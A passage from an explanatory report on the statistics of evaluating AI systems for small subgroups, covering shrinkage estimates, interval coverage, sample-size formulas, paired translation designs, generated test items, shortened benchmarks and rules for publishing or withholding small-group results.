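Emmenegger and colleagues asked whether chatbots change the substance of their answers to election questions when users state their race or party. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which were current around the 2024 American election. Each of the 72 tasks compared the answers given to two user descriptions on 186 questions. For 40 questions per task, five people rated how similar each pair of answers was in meaning, giving 14,400 ratings from 5,760 participants. A newer model, GPT-5-mini, rated the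 pairs for all 186 questions.

The borrowed adjustment narrowed the intervals, but nobody knows the true values for the human data, so the study can't show whether the intervals contained them. To check that, Emmenegger and colleagues ran a simulation that treated GPT-5-mini's ratings as the truth and used the older GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Borrowing again gave the smallest errors. But with few labels, the intervals contained the true value less often when the team used the same labels both to decide how much to trust the judge and to correct it. Fixing the degree of trust in advance largely avoided the problem.

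They also prove that, in large samples, borrowing improves on a tuned correction only when the relationship between human grades and the judge's grades is curved. This happens, for example, when the judge separates bad answers well but gives nearly all good ones the same grade. If the relationship is a straight line, the tuning already accounts for it.

### How 60% becomes 85%

The other methods do move a group's estimate towards the other groups' results. Suppose a system gets 12 of a group's 20 items right, or 60%, and the results for other groups predict 90%. The sampling variance V is 0.6 × 0.4/20 = 0.012, which gives a standard error of 11 points. If groups typically differ from their predictions by 5 points, A is 0.0025 and the weight on the group's own data is 0.0025/0.0145, or 17%, so the estimate is about 85%. If groups typically differ by 10 points, the weight is 45% and the estimate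 is about 76%.

If the true rate were 85%, a score of 12 or fewer would occur only about 0.6% of the time, so the report would contain a number that the group's own results almost rule out.

The pull depends on the number of items. The next table keeps the score at 60% and the prediction at 90%:

| Items | Right answers | Reported if groups differ by 5 points | Reported if groups differ by 10 points |
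|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 89% | 85% |
| 20 | 12 | 85% | 76% |
| 200 | 120 | 70% | 63% |
| 2,000 | 1,200 | 61% | 60% |

The less anyone tests the system on this group, the better its reported score. So shrinkage, which was supposed to make up for the neglect of small groups, can also encourage it. A developer who suspects a problem has a reason to use few test items, just as under the alarm rule.

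The pull can also work against a good system. If the system gets 19 of 20 items right for a group with a predicted rate of 80%, and groups typically differ by 5 points, the reported figure is about 88%. If the pass mark is 90%, the group might lose access to a system that works well for it because of other people's results.

How the tester calculates V can change the estimate noticeably. The calculation above used the usual plug-in formula, which relies on the group's own score. This formula gives the largest variance to scores near 50%, so it raises bad results a lot. It gives a perfect score a variance of zero, so a lucky 20 out of 20 stays at 100%. Herlihy et al. and Khodak et al. instead estimate one variance from all groups and divide it by the number of items in the group, which seems clearly better for small groups. If overall accuracy is around 90%, V is about 0.09/20, and the reported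 figures for 12 out of 20 become 79% and 69% instead of 85% and 76%.

When there are few groups, a very unusual one also raises the estimate of A, which weakens the pull. Among 20 groups that otherwise differ by 5 points, the group with 60% would raise the estimated typical difference to about 8 points. Among 200 groups, it would barely change that estimate, and the reported figure would stay near 84%.

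Herlihy and colleagues show this pull in data from the five commercial speech recognisers mentioned earlier. Black men had the highest error rates and white women the lowest. Structured regression moved both groups' estimates towards the middle, and moved them further when the analysis counted the 105 speakers instead of the 4,282 recordings. Khodak and colleagues say that SureMap's estimates are biased towards "less disparity", which could make a system look fairer than it is.

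### An average coverage of 95%

Confidence intervals don't necessarily reveal the problem. A good interval for a direct estimate has about 95% coverage for each group. The empirical Bayes intervals that Fogliato and colleagues use guarantee that coverage only on average across groups. If the intervals always contain the true value for 19 of 20 groups and never for the other one, the average coverage is exactly 95%.

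The group that loses out is not a random one. It is the group furthest from its prediction, and the fewer items it has, the worse its coverage. Suppose the true rate for the group with 20 items is 60%. The simplest interval for the weighted average uses a standard error of √(wV), which is 4.5 points if groups typically differ by 5. After 12 right answers, the interval runs from 76% to 94%. Over repeated samples of 20 items, such intervals would practically never contain 60%. If groups typically differ by 10 points, they would contain it about 40% of the time. (Fogliato and colleagues' intervals allow for some unusual groups and are wider, but they still offer no guarantee for any particular one.)

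Published tests of these methods mostly report average coverage. In the phi-4 test, coverage averaged between 93% and 95% for every method. The average over 34 task types would also be 94% if 33 of them had 97% coverage and one had none. That may well not have happened, but we can't rule it out from the average.

Fogliato and colleagues warn that people who overlook this may draw unsupported conclusions about individual groups. They also point out that someone who cares about only a few groups shouldn't minimise the average error over all of them. A Swahili speaker who wants to know how well a chatbot works in Swahili is in that position.

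### Making the borrowing safer

The pull does harm only when the prediction is wrong for the group, so better predictions reduce the harm. Suppose older models also did badly for the group with 12 right answers out of 20, and a predictor that uses their results gives 70% instead of 90%. With the same A, the reported figure is then 68% instead of 85%. For a language, useful predictors might include older models' results on the same items and results in closely related languages. Predictors that do about equally well on single questions can differ in how useful they are for groups. In the table for phi-4, the mathematics model and the general model predicted individual answers about equally well, but the general model was more useful for predicting whole task types.

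Testers can also check predictions against labels they have held back. Kawano and colleagues divide the labelled answers into five parts, fit each method on four and compare its estimates with direct estimates from the fifth. A plain comparison overstates the error because the direct estimates are noisy too. In the PRISM test, it overstated the chosen method's error by a factor of four. Correcting for this noise reduced the overstatement to 7%.

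But this validates a method over all groups together. A group with 20 items has only four in each part, far too few to tell whether the method works for that group. In the PRISM test, the validation score also weighted groups by their share of the traffic, so the smallest groups had the least influence on which method scored best. Equal weights would better suit a tester who worries about small groups.

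Miller and colleagues advise going back to the direct estimate where the model fits a group badly, which is a sensible safeguard. A simple way to check the fit, without extra labels, is to compare the group's score with its prediction. Scores should scatter around their predictions with a standard deviation of √(A + V), which is about 8 points for a predicted score of 90%, 20 items and groups that differ by 5 points. A score of 60% would be more than three standard deviations below the prediction, so the prediction probably doesn't fit this group, and averaging it in would be a mistake. With five items, the standard deviation is about 14 points, and three right answers would not stand out. The check is therefore weakest for the smallest groups, whose estimates shrinkage changes most.

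The cheapest safeguard is to publish the figures side by side. For the group with 20 items, assuming that groups differ by 5 points, they would be:

| Figure | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the group's own 20 items | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| Prediction from other groups | 90% | (80% to 100%, if the group is typical) |
| Weighted average, with 17% of the weight on the group's own items | 85% | 76% to 94% |

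The first interval is a Wilson interval. With a pass mark of 75%, the lower-end rule would fail the system on the first row but pass it on the last, and a reader who saw only the last row would have no reason to suspect a problem. Smoothed figures are useful for an overview of many groups because they keep small groups from filling the top and bottom places by luck. The first row is the better guide to whether the system is good enough for this group, because five-sixths of the weight in the last row comes from other people's results.

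## How many items does a subgroup need, and how should they be sampled?

About 140 items are enough to measure a subgroup's score to within five points, if the score is around 90%. To have a good chance of detecting a five-point gap between two groups, a tester needs nearly 700 items per group, or about half as many if both groups get versions of the same items. A benchmark can often reach 140 items for its small groups without a bigger budget by setting a minimum number of items for every group.

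### Planning formulas

To measure a score of about p with a margin of error m, a tester needs

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

To detect a gap between two groups with true rates p₁ and p₂, the number for each group is

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.842)², where 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level and 0.842 from requiring 80% *power*, an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real.

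| Goal | Items needed |
|---|---|
| Measure a score of 90% to within 5 points | about 138 |
| Measure a score of 90% to within 3 points | about 384 |
| Show that a failure rate is below 1% | about 300, with no failures |
| Detect a gap between 90% and 80% | about 196 per group |
| Detect a gap between 90% and 85% | about 680 per group |
| Show that two groups are within 5 points of each other, if both are at 90% | about 620 per group |

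All of these assume independent items. If the items come from templates, the tester has to multiply the numbers by the design effect.

Scores near 50% need more items because they vary most. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) planned for 796 responses per condition to detect a difference between 50% and 57%. Detecting a five-point gap near 90% requires fewer responses, even though that gap is smaller.

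The 300 items for a failure rate are a bare minimum, because they are enough only if the system has no failures. A system with a true failure rate of 0.1% completes 300 items without a failure only 74% of the time. Allowing one failure raises the requirement to 473 items, and the same system then passes 92% of the time.

The number of items needed to show that two rates are nearly equal rises quickly as the margin shrinks. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) calculates how many items it takes to show that a model still works as well after being compressed to make it cheaper to run. The median was 825 items for a margin of three points, 1,855 for two points and 7,420 for one.

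If people have to grade the answers, prediction-powered inference reduces the number of human grades needed. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives formulas for planning that number. If the judge's grades explain half of the variation in the human grades, the 138 human grades in the table fall to 69 when the judge grades a very large number of other answers, and to 91 when it grades only 200.

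### Using the same items for both groups

Much of the noise in a comparison comes from one group happening to get harder items. A *paired design* removes this noise by posing each item in two versions, for example in English and in Swahili. Items that the system gets right in both versions, or wrong in both, don't count towards the gap. If the system fails a share b of the items only in the second version and a share c only in the first, then

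number of pairs = 7.85 × (b + c − (b − c)²) / (b − c)²

Suppose the system fails 8% of items only in Swahili, 3% only in English and 7% in both. It scores 85% in Swahili and 90% in English, so the gap is again five points, but about 340 pairs are enough to detect it. Without pairing, the tester would need 680 items in each language.

The saving from pairing depends on how strongly failures in the two languages are correlated. If they were unrelated, pairing would save nothing. With a correlation of 0.3, roughly the figure for the translated arithmetic questions in MGSM, the tester would need about 480 pairs. In the best case, where the system fails everything in Swahili that it fails in English plus another 5%, 150 pairs would be enough.

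All of this assumes that translation leaves an item's meaning and difficulty unchanged. If translators make 3% of the items unanswerable, a system that is equally good in both languages will show a gap of nearly three points, however many pairs the tester uses. This is a common risk. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) audited 51 multilingual benchmarks and found that translations made up 56% of their dataset-language combinations. It warns that translation introduces errors and an English-centred worldview.

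Fortunately, the paired design also shows where to look. Among 340 pairs in the example, the system gets different results on about 37. A native speaker can check all 37 for bad translations, including the ten or so where the system did better in Swahili. (Checking only the items that count against Swahili would bias the result the other way.)

Comparisons can also be paired within one language, which requires no translation. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) studied how pruning, which deletes some of a model's internal connections, affects the language model Qwen3-8B. The paper posed the same 200 questions per language in three formats, some of which showed the model possible answers, so each comparison of formats stayed within one language. The same approach works for comparing a system before and after a change. This matters for small groups because a change can hurt one language much more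 than another. At one pruning setting, accuracy without answer choices fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili.

### A gap that a few hundred faces could settle

Detecting a large gap takes far fewer items. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that classify faces by gender. One existing US government benchmark had 500 people, of whom only 22 (4.4%) were darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a new benchmark from photos of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose three African and three European countries that ranked high for the share of women in parliament.

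The group shares in the paper work out at 271 darker-skinned women, 318 darker-skinned men, 296 lighter-skinned women and 385 lighter-skinned men, for a total of 1,270. IBM's program had an error rate of 34.7% for darker-skinned women (94 errors out of 271) and 0.3% for lighter-skinned men (one out of 385).

(The paper defines its error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which would usually mean the share of the program's "female" labels that were wrong. But the published figures for the combined groups only add up if it is the share of each group's members that the program misclassified, so these are the right denominators.)

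The Wilson intervals for the error rate run from 29% to 41% for darker-skinned women and from 0.05% to 1.5% for lighter-skinned men, and the interval for the gap runs from about 29 to 40 points. The samples were large enough to show that the program worked much worse for darker-skinned women. Even 20 faces from each group would have produced a significant difference about 86% of the time.

The same benchmark would be much less useful for testing a modern system with a small accuracy gap. If a system were right for 90% of the lighter-skinned men and 85% of the darker-skinned women, a test with these group sizes would miss the gap about half the time.

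Some of the paper's own subgroups were also small. The European photos tended to be sharper than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on only the South African photos, which were more even in quality. IBM's error rate for the 154 darker-skinned women was still 33.1%, which is good evidence that photo quality wasn't the main cause of the errors. None of the three programs made a mistake on the 27 lighter-skinned women, but with so few, error rates of up to 12% would fit the data.

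### Dividing a budget of 2,000 items

Suppose a benchmark builder can afford 2,000 items for ten groups. One group makes up 50% of users, eight make up 6% each, and the smallest makes up 2%. The system scores 90% for all of them. The table compares three ways of dividing the items:

| Allocation | Items for the smallest group | Its margin | Items for the largest group | Its margin | Margin for the overall score |
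|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to users | 40 | ±9.3 points | 1,000 | ±1.9 points | ±1.3 points |
| Equal | 200 | ±4.2 points | 200 | ±4.2 points | ±2.2 points |
| 139 for each of the nine smaller groups, the rest for the largest | 139 | ±5.0 points | 749 | ±2.1 points | ±1.4 points |

Drawing items at random from real use naturally produces a proportional sample, which gives the most precise overall score here but also recreates the first condition for uncertainty bias. Sampling every group equally cuts the smallest group's margin of error by more than half, but makes the overall score noticeably less precise.

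The third option seems clearly the best of the three. It brings every group to within five points and barely reduces overall precision, because the largest group has so many items that losing 251 makes little difference.

With unequal sampling, the builder can no longer calculate the overall score by counting right answers, because small groups now have more than their share of the items. The overall score has to weight each group's score by the group's share of users:

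overall score = sum of (share of users × group's score)

Suppose the system scores 95% for the largest group, 90% for each of the middle eight and 60% for the smallest, and each group has 200 items. The share of right answers is 87.5%, which is the average across groups. Weighting the groups by their share of users gives 91.9%, the average across users. Either figure can be useful, but a report has to make clear which one it gives.

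Weighting makes the overall estimate less precise, which is why the overall margin grows in the table. With equal shares, the 2,000 items are as informative about the average user as 716 items sampled in proportion. With the minimum of 139, they are as informative as about 1,840.

*Variance-based allocation* gives more items to groups whose results vary more. The best-known version, Neyman allocation, sets a group's number of items in proportion to its share of users times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's expected score. This makes the overall score as precise as possible, but does little to make a small group's score more precise. If the builder expects the smallest group to score 70% instead of 90%, Neyman allocation gives it 60 items instead of 40, and its margin of error is still about 12 points.

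A builder who wants the same margin for every group should instead make the number of items proportional to p(1 − p) alone. The smallest group then gets 412 items, the others get about 176 each, and every margin is 4.4 points. If all groups have the same expected score, this method gives each group the same number of items, while Neyman allocation gives each a number proportional to its size.

Both versions require a guess at each group's score before the test, and a small pilot can make that guess misleading. If the system gets all ten pilot items right, p(1 − p) is zero and the formula gives the group no further items. Adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer before calculating p avoids this, but a fixed minimum number of items per group is simpler and hard to get wrong.

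### Equal group sizes in practice

Equal subgroup sizes are easy to arrange when a program writes the items. In *Silenced Biases*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark to test which group models associate with a description, such as a strong job candidate. It covers 16 categories, including race and nationality. Each category has 300 questions, made from 30 descriptions in ten wordings, and every question offers all ten groups in the category as possible answers, so each group appears equally often.

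A model with no preference would pick each group 10% of the time. With 300 independent questions, the margin of error for that share would be 3.4 percentage points. But ten wordings of the same description are not independent. If their results have a correlation of 0.3, the margin rises to about 6.5 points.

Making subgroups equal in size helps only the groups on the list. The ten nationalities are American, Iranian, Russian, Iraqi, British, Indian, Ukrainian, Chinese, Israeli and French. None is African or Latin American, so there are no items for people from those regions.

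Another way to equalise groups is to discard items from the larger one. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) does this when it compares how models rank on questions that do and don't need cultural knowledge, so that unequal sample sizes don't distort the comparison. This makes sense for rankings, which get noisier with fewer items, but it would be a mistake for an ordinary comparison of scores. With 1,000 items in one group and 20 in the other, discarding 980 raises the margin of error for the gap between their scores from 13 points to 19 without making the small group's score any more precise.

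### Can a computer write the missing items?

If real data about a subgroup are scarce, a tester can try to generate more. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) presents a method called 3S for tabular data, such as patient records. The tester trains a generative model on the whole real test set, so that the model learns how features such as age, diagnosis and outcome relate to one another. The tester then uses it to generate many artificial records from one subgroup and measures the accuracy of the system being tested on them.

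The artificial records contain no new information about the group. Like shrinkage, 3S uses data from outside the group, for example by assuming that blood pressure predicts an outcome in much the same way for a small subgroup as for other patients.

Van Breugel and colleagues tested 3S on five medical and financial datasets, using a much larger set of real records as the truth. For small subgroups such as ethnic minorities, 3S was more accurate than both the real test data alone and the model-based metrics of Miller, Gatys and colleagues. For subgroups defined by two attributes, the average error fell from 20.3 to 11.9. Achieving the same reduction by collecting more data would take almost three times as many real records.

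Van Breugel and colleagues estimate uncertainty by training several generative models and measuring how much their results differ. In their tests, the resulting intervals contained the true value more often than bootstrap intervals did. But all the models learn from the same few records about the group, so their results can be similar and still be wrong. The researchers also warn that the method can fail when there are only a handful of real records, which is when a tester would most want to use it.

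These results don't carry over to questions written by a language model. In 3S, the generative model learns from real records of the people concerned. A language model asked to write 1,000 medical questions as Igala speakers would ask them would rely on its training data, which may contain very little about them.

The main objection to model-generated questions is that they have the same gaps as the model's knowledge. Suppose they cover the topics of 70% of a group's real questions and miss the other 30%. The system under test scores 95% on the covered topics and 60% on the rest, so its true score is 84.5%. On 1,000 generated questions it would score about 95%, with a margin of error of 1.4 points, but that score would be more than 10 points too high. A random sample of 40 real questions would have a margin of error of 11 points, but its typical error would be about 6 points.

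The problem is probably worse if the model being tested, or a closely related one, also writes the questions. The topics missing from the questions are then likely to be the ones the tested model does badly on.

Native speakers can catch mistakes in the generated questions, such as an unnatural phrase or a wrong answer key, but their review doesn't reveal what is missing because they see only the questions that the model wrote. It would be better if the speakers first collected real questions or listed the topics that matter to them. The language model could then write variations, though the number of independent items would still depend mostly on how many topics the speakers supplied.

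### What happens when somebody shortens the benchmark

Running a large benchmark is expensive, so many researchers look for a small selection of items that predicts the full score. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 119 papers on the subject in *Are We Testing Too Much?* and cite evidence that less than 20% of the items in some well-known benchmarks can give results close to those of the full set. *Scales++* (2025) uses 0.25% of the items in a collection of benchmarks to predict scores with an average error of 3.2%.

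These results are about overall scores, which can stay accurate even when the sample contains almost no items about a small group. If a tester draws 100 items at random from a benchmark of 2,000 that has 40 items about some group, the sample will contain two of them on average, and none about 13% of the time.

Some methods exclude a part of the benchmark from the calculation when none of its items are selected. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026), for example, leaves benchmarks with no selected items out of all its averages. This is hard to avoid, since there are no scores to average, but a reader who sees only the total wouldn't notice the omission. *CoT-Core* (2026) handles a similar case more openly. Its smallest setting kept only one question from a test of graduate-level science, and the paper omitted the result as statistically meaningless.

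Choosing items by how well they predict other scores can be worse for an unusual group than choosing them at random. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, looks for a few benchmarks that predict the results on all the others, and recommends a method that favours benchmarks whose scores closely track those of many others. In Smola's example, the method skips an outlier that correlates with nothing else, because running it would reveal only its own score. That is sensible for predicting most of the scores, but a language in which systems succeed and fail for different reasons than in English would also be an outlier. The method could therefore skip that language, even though its score can't be predicted from the rest.

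The best evidence on how short a benchmark can be comes from *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025), which used results from hundreds of models to check how often a shortened benchmark ranks two models in the same order as the full one. With ten questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, no method of choosing questions could reliably rank models less than 3.5 points apart. Ranking similar models often took about 250 questions, and at that size, choosing questions at random worked about as well as the specialised methods.

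Yauney and colleagues also tried drawing the same number of questions from each subject. Across the 47 MMLU subjects in their study, 250 questions is about five per subject. That can be enough to rank models overall, but with five questions, a subject's own score can change only in steps of 20 percentage points. The study groups questions by academic subject and task type, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy a demographic group or a small language loses. But five questions would give equally coarse scores for those groups, and small languages would be unlikely to fare better.

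Some shortened benchmarks are designed to preserve their subgroups. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reduces a coding test from 350 tasks to 80, with ten tasks for each of eight groups of programming languages. It selects the tasks so that both the overall results and those within each group stay close to the results on the full test. This keeps every group in the test, but ten tasks per group are still few, and the shortened test may match the full one less closely for new systems that behave differently from those used to select the tasks.

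A simpler solution for small groups is to keep all their items. If 40 of a benchmark's 2,000 items are about one group, leaving those 40 out saves at most 2% of the cost of running the benchmark. A tester can instead cut the 1,000 items for the largest group to 250 and still measure that group's score to within four points.

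## When should a small group's result be published, merged or withheld?

Evaluators should usually publish a small group's result with its confidence interval, even if the interval is very wide. Merging the group with others can hide a failure that affects only that group, and withholding the result hides that failure completely. The best reasons to withhold a result are that it would reveal something about real people, or that the items are too biased for any interval to be right. Some official rules are stricter, partly because statistical agencies wrote them for reports with no room for intervals.

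Suppose again that a benchmark has 1,000 items in English and 20 in Swahili, and that a system gets 950 and 17 of them right. The evaluator has four options for the Swahili result:

| Option | What the reader learns | What can stay hidden | Privacy risk if the items come from real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish with an interval | The score, and how far off it may be | Errors that intervals leave out, such as bad translations | Highest, since small counts can reveal individual results |
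| Publish with a warning | The score, and that it is unreliable | A large gap that readers dismiss because of the warning | The same |
| Merge with other groups | A more precise average for the merged group | A failure in one group that good results in others offset | Lower |
| Withhold | At most, that there were too few items | Any failure, however bad | Lowest, unless readers can work out the missing figure |

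### Warnings without numbers

A verbal warning about a small group's result doesn't show how uncertain the result is. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) tested a language model that simulates how people answer surveys. The model's agreement with real respondents, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.85 overall but only 0.40 for conservatives. The paper calls such gaps "suggestive" because small subgroups have wide intervals, and it puts the full intervals in an appendix. This is honest, but readers can't tell from the word alone whether the true figure for conservatives could be 0.8.

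Some agencies mark unreliable estimates with a symbol instead. The Arkansas Department of Health's *Small Numbers Standards* (2025) recommends marking an estimate if its standard error is more than 25% of the estimate. The standard error for 17 right answers out of 20 is 8 points. That is 9% of the accuracy (85%) but 53% of the error rate (15%), so the same 20 answers get a mark only if the evaluator reports the error rate instead of the accuracy. The department also recommends including confidence intervals, which don't have this problem.

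A warning symbol can be unreliable too. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American school students, used to put an exclamation mark next to some estimates to warn that their standard errors might be wrong. NAEP stopped using the symbol after research on the 2003 data found that it was a poor indicator, according to *Minimum School and Student Sample Sizes for Reporting Group Results*, a guide from the National Center for Education Statistics, which runs the test.

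### What merging hides

Suppose a benchmark has 20 items in each of five languages. A system gets 19 right in each of four languages and 10 right in the fifth. The merged score is 86%, with an interval from 78% to 91%. That is a reasonable estimate of the average, but it doesn't describe the system's performance in any one language, since it scored 95% in four and 50% in the fifth.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026) give a more extreme example in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a review of research on making AI models represent the range of views that people hold. Two groups are the same size, and 80% of the first and 20% of the second prefer option A. A model predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second. The merged prediction of 50% is exactly right, although the model has reversed the two groups' preferences.

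Evaluators often merge the leftover small groups into a category such as "other", even when the groups have little in common. Herlihy and colleagues describe this practice and warn that harms to intersectional subgroups can then go unnoticed. If "other" scores low, someone has to find out which group caused the low score before anyone can act on it.

Merging several rounds of data from a small group is more useful than merging the group with others, because its result stays separate. *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017) suggests combining several years of survey data as an alternative to combining subgroups. A benchmark can similarly combine several rounds of testing in the same language if each round has new items and tests the same version of the system.

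Merging groups makes sense if the decision concerns all of them, such as whether to release a product across West Africa. The evaluator should then choose the groups before seeing the results and list the separate scores below the merged one. Wu and Bodhwani also suggest checking whether conclusions hold under other plausible groupings.

### What withholding hides

NAEP publishes a group's results only if at least 62 students from that group took the test. In 2019, 11 states had too few Black students in their grade 8 mathematics samples, so policymakers there got no average for Black students (Yavuz and Grekov, 2026, *An Appraisal of Small Area Estimation Methods*). The median sample in those states was 43 Black students, and the smallest was 20.

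Yavuz and Grekov tested whether statistical models could fill the gap. They treated results from the full samples of Black students in Georgia, North Carolina, South Carolina and Virginia as the true values, then repeatedly drew small samples from them. Model estimates from 43 students were more accurate than direct estimates from 62 students in about 94% of comparisons. The best model had average errors of 0.4 to 2.2 points on NAEP's scale, compared with 3.0 to 5.3 for the direct estimates. The models still did better with 20 students.

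So NAEP withholds results that could be more accurate than some it publishes. But the best model relied on results from earlier rounds of NAEP, and a new AI system would have no earlier results to use. The four states also had large samples of Black students, and the models may do worse in states where there are few. Yavuz and Grekov recommend direct estimates wherever samples are large enough.

A minimum of 30 items would also let a developer avoid publishing an embarrassing result by writing only 29.

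Withholding makes more sense when the items are biased, because the interval doesn't account for bias. The Oregon Office of Health Analytics' *Small Numbers Reporting Guidelines* suggest replacing a biased result with a note like "not available due to selection bias". Readers can then see why the result is missing, which they couldn't learn from a blank cell.

### When the items come from real people

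Publishing a small group's result can reveal private information if the test items are patient records, job applications or private chats. For example, if a hospital reports that an AI system classified all four of its patients from some ethnic group as likely to have a psychiatric illness, anyone who knows one of the four learns how the system classified that person. Publishing the score on the 20 Swahili questions doesn't threaten anybody's privacy if someone wrote them for the test.

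ATHN, an American research network for blood disorders, requires users of its data to conceal counts of five or fewer, including zero. They can merge categories or leave the small counts out. Leaving out one count often isn't enough, because readers can work it out by subtracting the other counts from the total. The evaluator then has to conceal a second count or the total as well.

Publishing the interval without the score doesn't hide the score either, because readers can calculate it from the interval. For example, a Wilson interval from 30% to 95% corresponds to three right answers out of four.

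New York City's rules for hiring software take little account of this. Since July 2023, employers in the city may use software to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), requires employers to publish the number of applicants in each group and the share that the software selected or scored above the median. One of its made-up examples includes two groups of four people. If nobody in one of these groups had scored above the median, the published table would reveal every member's result.

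### Four thresholds

The four rules below lead to different decisions about the 20 Swahili items. The first comes from Arawjo's software package evalstats, and the second from the US National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS).

| Rule | Minimum | Main reason | Result for the 20 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| evalstats | 15 items | Below this, the methods come with no guarantees | Published |
| NCHS | 30 people, and an interval less than 30 points wide | Large reports need an automatic rule | Withheld |
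| NAEP | 62 students from at least five sampling areas | An 80% chance of detecting a large difference | Withheld |
| New York hiring audits | 2% of the data | (The notice gives none) | The auditor may leave out the comparison |

The minimum of 15 in evalstats applies both to items and to human labels used to correct a judge model. Arawjo describes it as loosely based on simulations, in which limiting false positives without missing real differences was hardest at about 15 items. The minimum is a reasonable default for software that chooses its methods automatically, but a poor reason to withhold a result. Faruna tested four West African languages with 14 prompts each, one below the minimum, and refusals were still significantly less common in three of them than in English. A count such as "5 refusals out of 14" is worth publishing even if the evaluator prefers not to calculate statistics.

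NAEP's minimum comes from a power calculation. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between a group and the whole population with 80% probability takes 7.85/0.5², or about 31 independent students. NAEP selects areas first and then schools and students within them, which roughly doubles the variance and raises the number needed to about 62. Half a standard deviation is about 20 points on the grade 8 mathematics scale, but some researchers treat a difference of 3 points as important. A group that meets the minimum can therefore still have a very imprecise average.

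NCES requires at least five sampling areas because, with fewer, the standard error itself would be too uncertain. A benchmark built from four templates has the same problem, which a rule that counts only items would miss. NCHS sends results to a reviewer if there are fewer than eight degrees of freedom, usually calculated as sampling areas minus strata. By that rule, each group in a simple benchmark made from templates would need at least nine templates to avoid review.

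### Fixed counts or interval widths?

NCHS withholds a percentage in any of these cases:

- It is based on fewer than 30 people, or on an effective sample size below 30.
- Its Clopper–Pearson interval is at least 30 percentage points wide.
- The interval is more than 5 points wide and also wider than 130% of the percentage itself.

A reviewer decides what to do with results of exactly 0% or 100% that pass the other checks. Parker and colleagues explain that finding no cases can be important, especially for rare conditions. The same is true of finding no unsafe answers in a safety test.

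Judging results by the width of their intervals has the advantage of distinguishing between scores that a fixed item count treats alike. On 100 items, for example, a score of 95% is much more precise than a score of 50%. The standard also seems to withhold fewer results than earlier rules did. Parker (2022), in *NCHS Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts*, reports that it generally led the agency to publish more estimates.

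For AI benchmarks, however, interval width has a serious drawback because it depends on the score. With 30 items, 25 right answers give an interval from 65% to 94%, which is 29 points wide, so the result is published. With 24 right answers, the interval is 31 points wide and the result is withheld. If the system's true accuracy for the group is 85%, the result is published about 71% of the time, and the published scores average 88% (assuming that the reviewer accepts perfect scores). If the true accuracy is 60%, the result is published less than 1% of the time.

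The rule therefore hides the results that readers most need to see. This matters less for health statistics, where a percentage near 50% isn't usually a sign of failure. An evaluator who wants a width rule can avoid this by calculating the width before the test, from an assumed score such as 80%. The rule is then equivalent to a minimum number of effective items, and the chosen width is the reason for that minimum.

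The third case, which compares the interval's width with the percentage, also depends on wording. Suppose a system gives one unsafe answer across 100 prompts. The interval for the unsafe rate runs from about 0% to 5.4%. Its width is more than five times the 1% rate, so the standard requires withholding the result. But if the evaluator reports that 99% of answers were safe, the standard allows publication, with a footnote that the opposite figure may be unreliable.

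Parker and colleagues designed the standard for reports that can't show the uncertainty of each estimate, such as the agency's annual report on the nation's health, which replaces unreliable estimates with an asterisk. They recommend giving intervals whenever there is space, and allow unreliable estimates in shorter reports if they come with a justification and a footnote. Benchmark results usually appear online, where there is plenty of space for intervals.

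### New York's 2% rule

The New York audits compare groups by impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Auditors calculate it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. They may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but they have to justify this and still publish the group's size and selection rate.

The table of combinations in the notice's main example covers 2,571 people, so an auditor could leave out groups of up to 51. One such group is the 17 Native American women, and the software selected seven of them. Their ratio of 0.79 is the lowest in the table and the only one below 0.8, the usual warning level in American employment guidelines.

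Leaving out the ratio would hide the table's only warning sign. But if the software had selected one more woman, the ratio would have been 0.90. The Wilson interval for the selection rate runs from 22% to 64%, which corresponds to ratios from about 0.4 to 1.2. The rule doesn't require an interval, but a reader who sees this one will notice the low ratio without mistaking it for proof of discrimination.

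A percentage is also a strange way to define a small sample, because precision depends on the number of people, not their share. In the notice's other example, with 168 applicants, groups of four make up 2.4% and can't be left out. One of them has a ratio of 0.67, which would rise to 1.00 if one more person scored above the median. By contrast, NYU Langone Health, a hospital group, said in a public comment on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023) that it had received 368,536 applications in a year. An audit of all of them could leave out a group of 7,370 people, even though that is enough to measure a selection rate to within about one percentage point.

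Holistic AI, an auditing company, traces the 2% threshold to clarifications of federal guidelines on employee selection. The city added the exemption only in the final version of the rule. The rule's effect depends on enforcement, which state auditors found "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They criticised the city's handling of complaints and its inaccurate reviews of employers' compliance.

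### What other laws and guidance ask for

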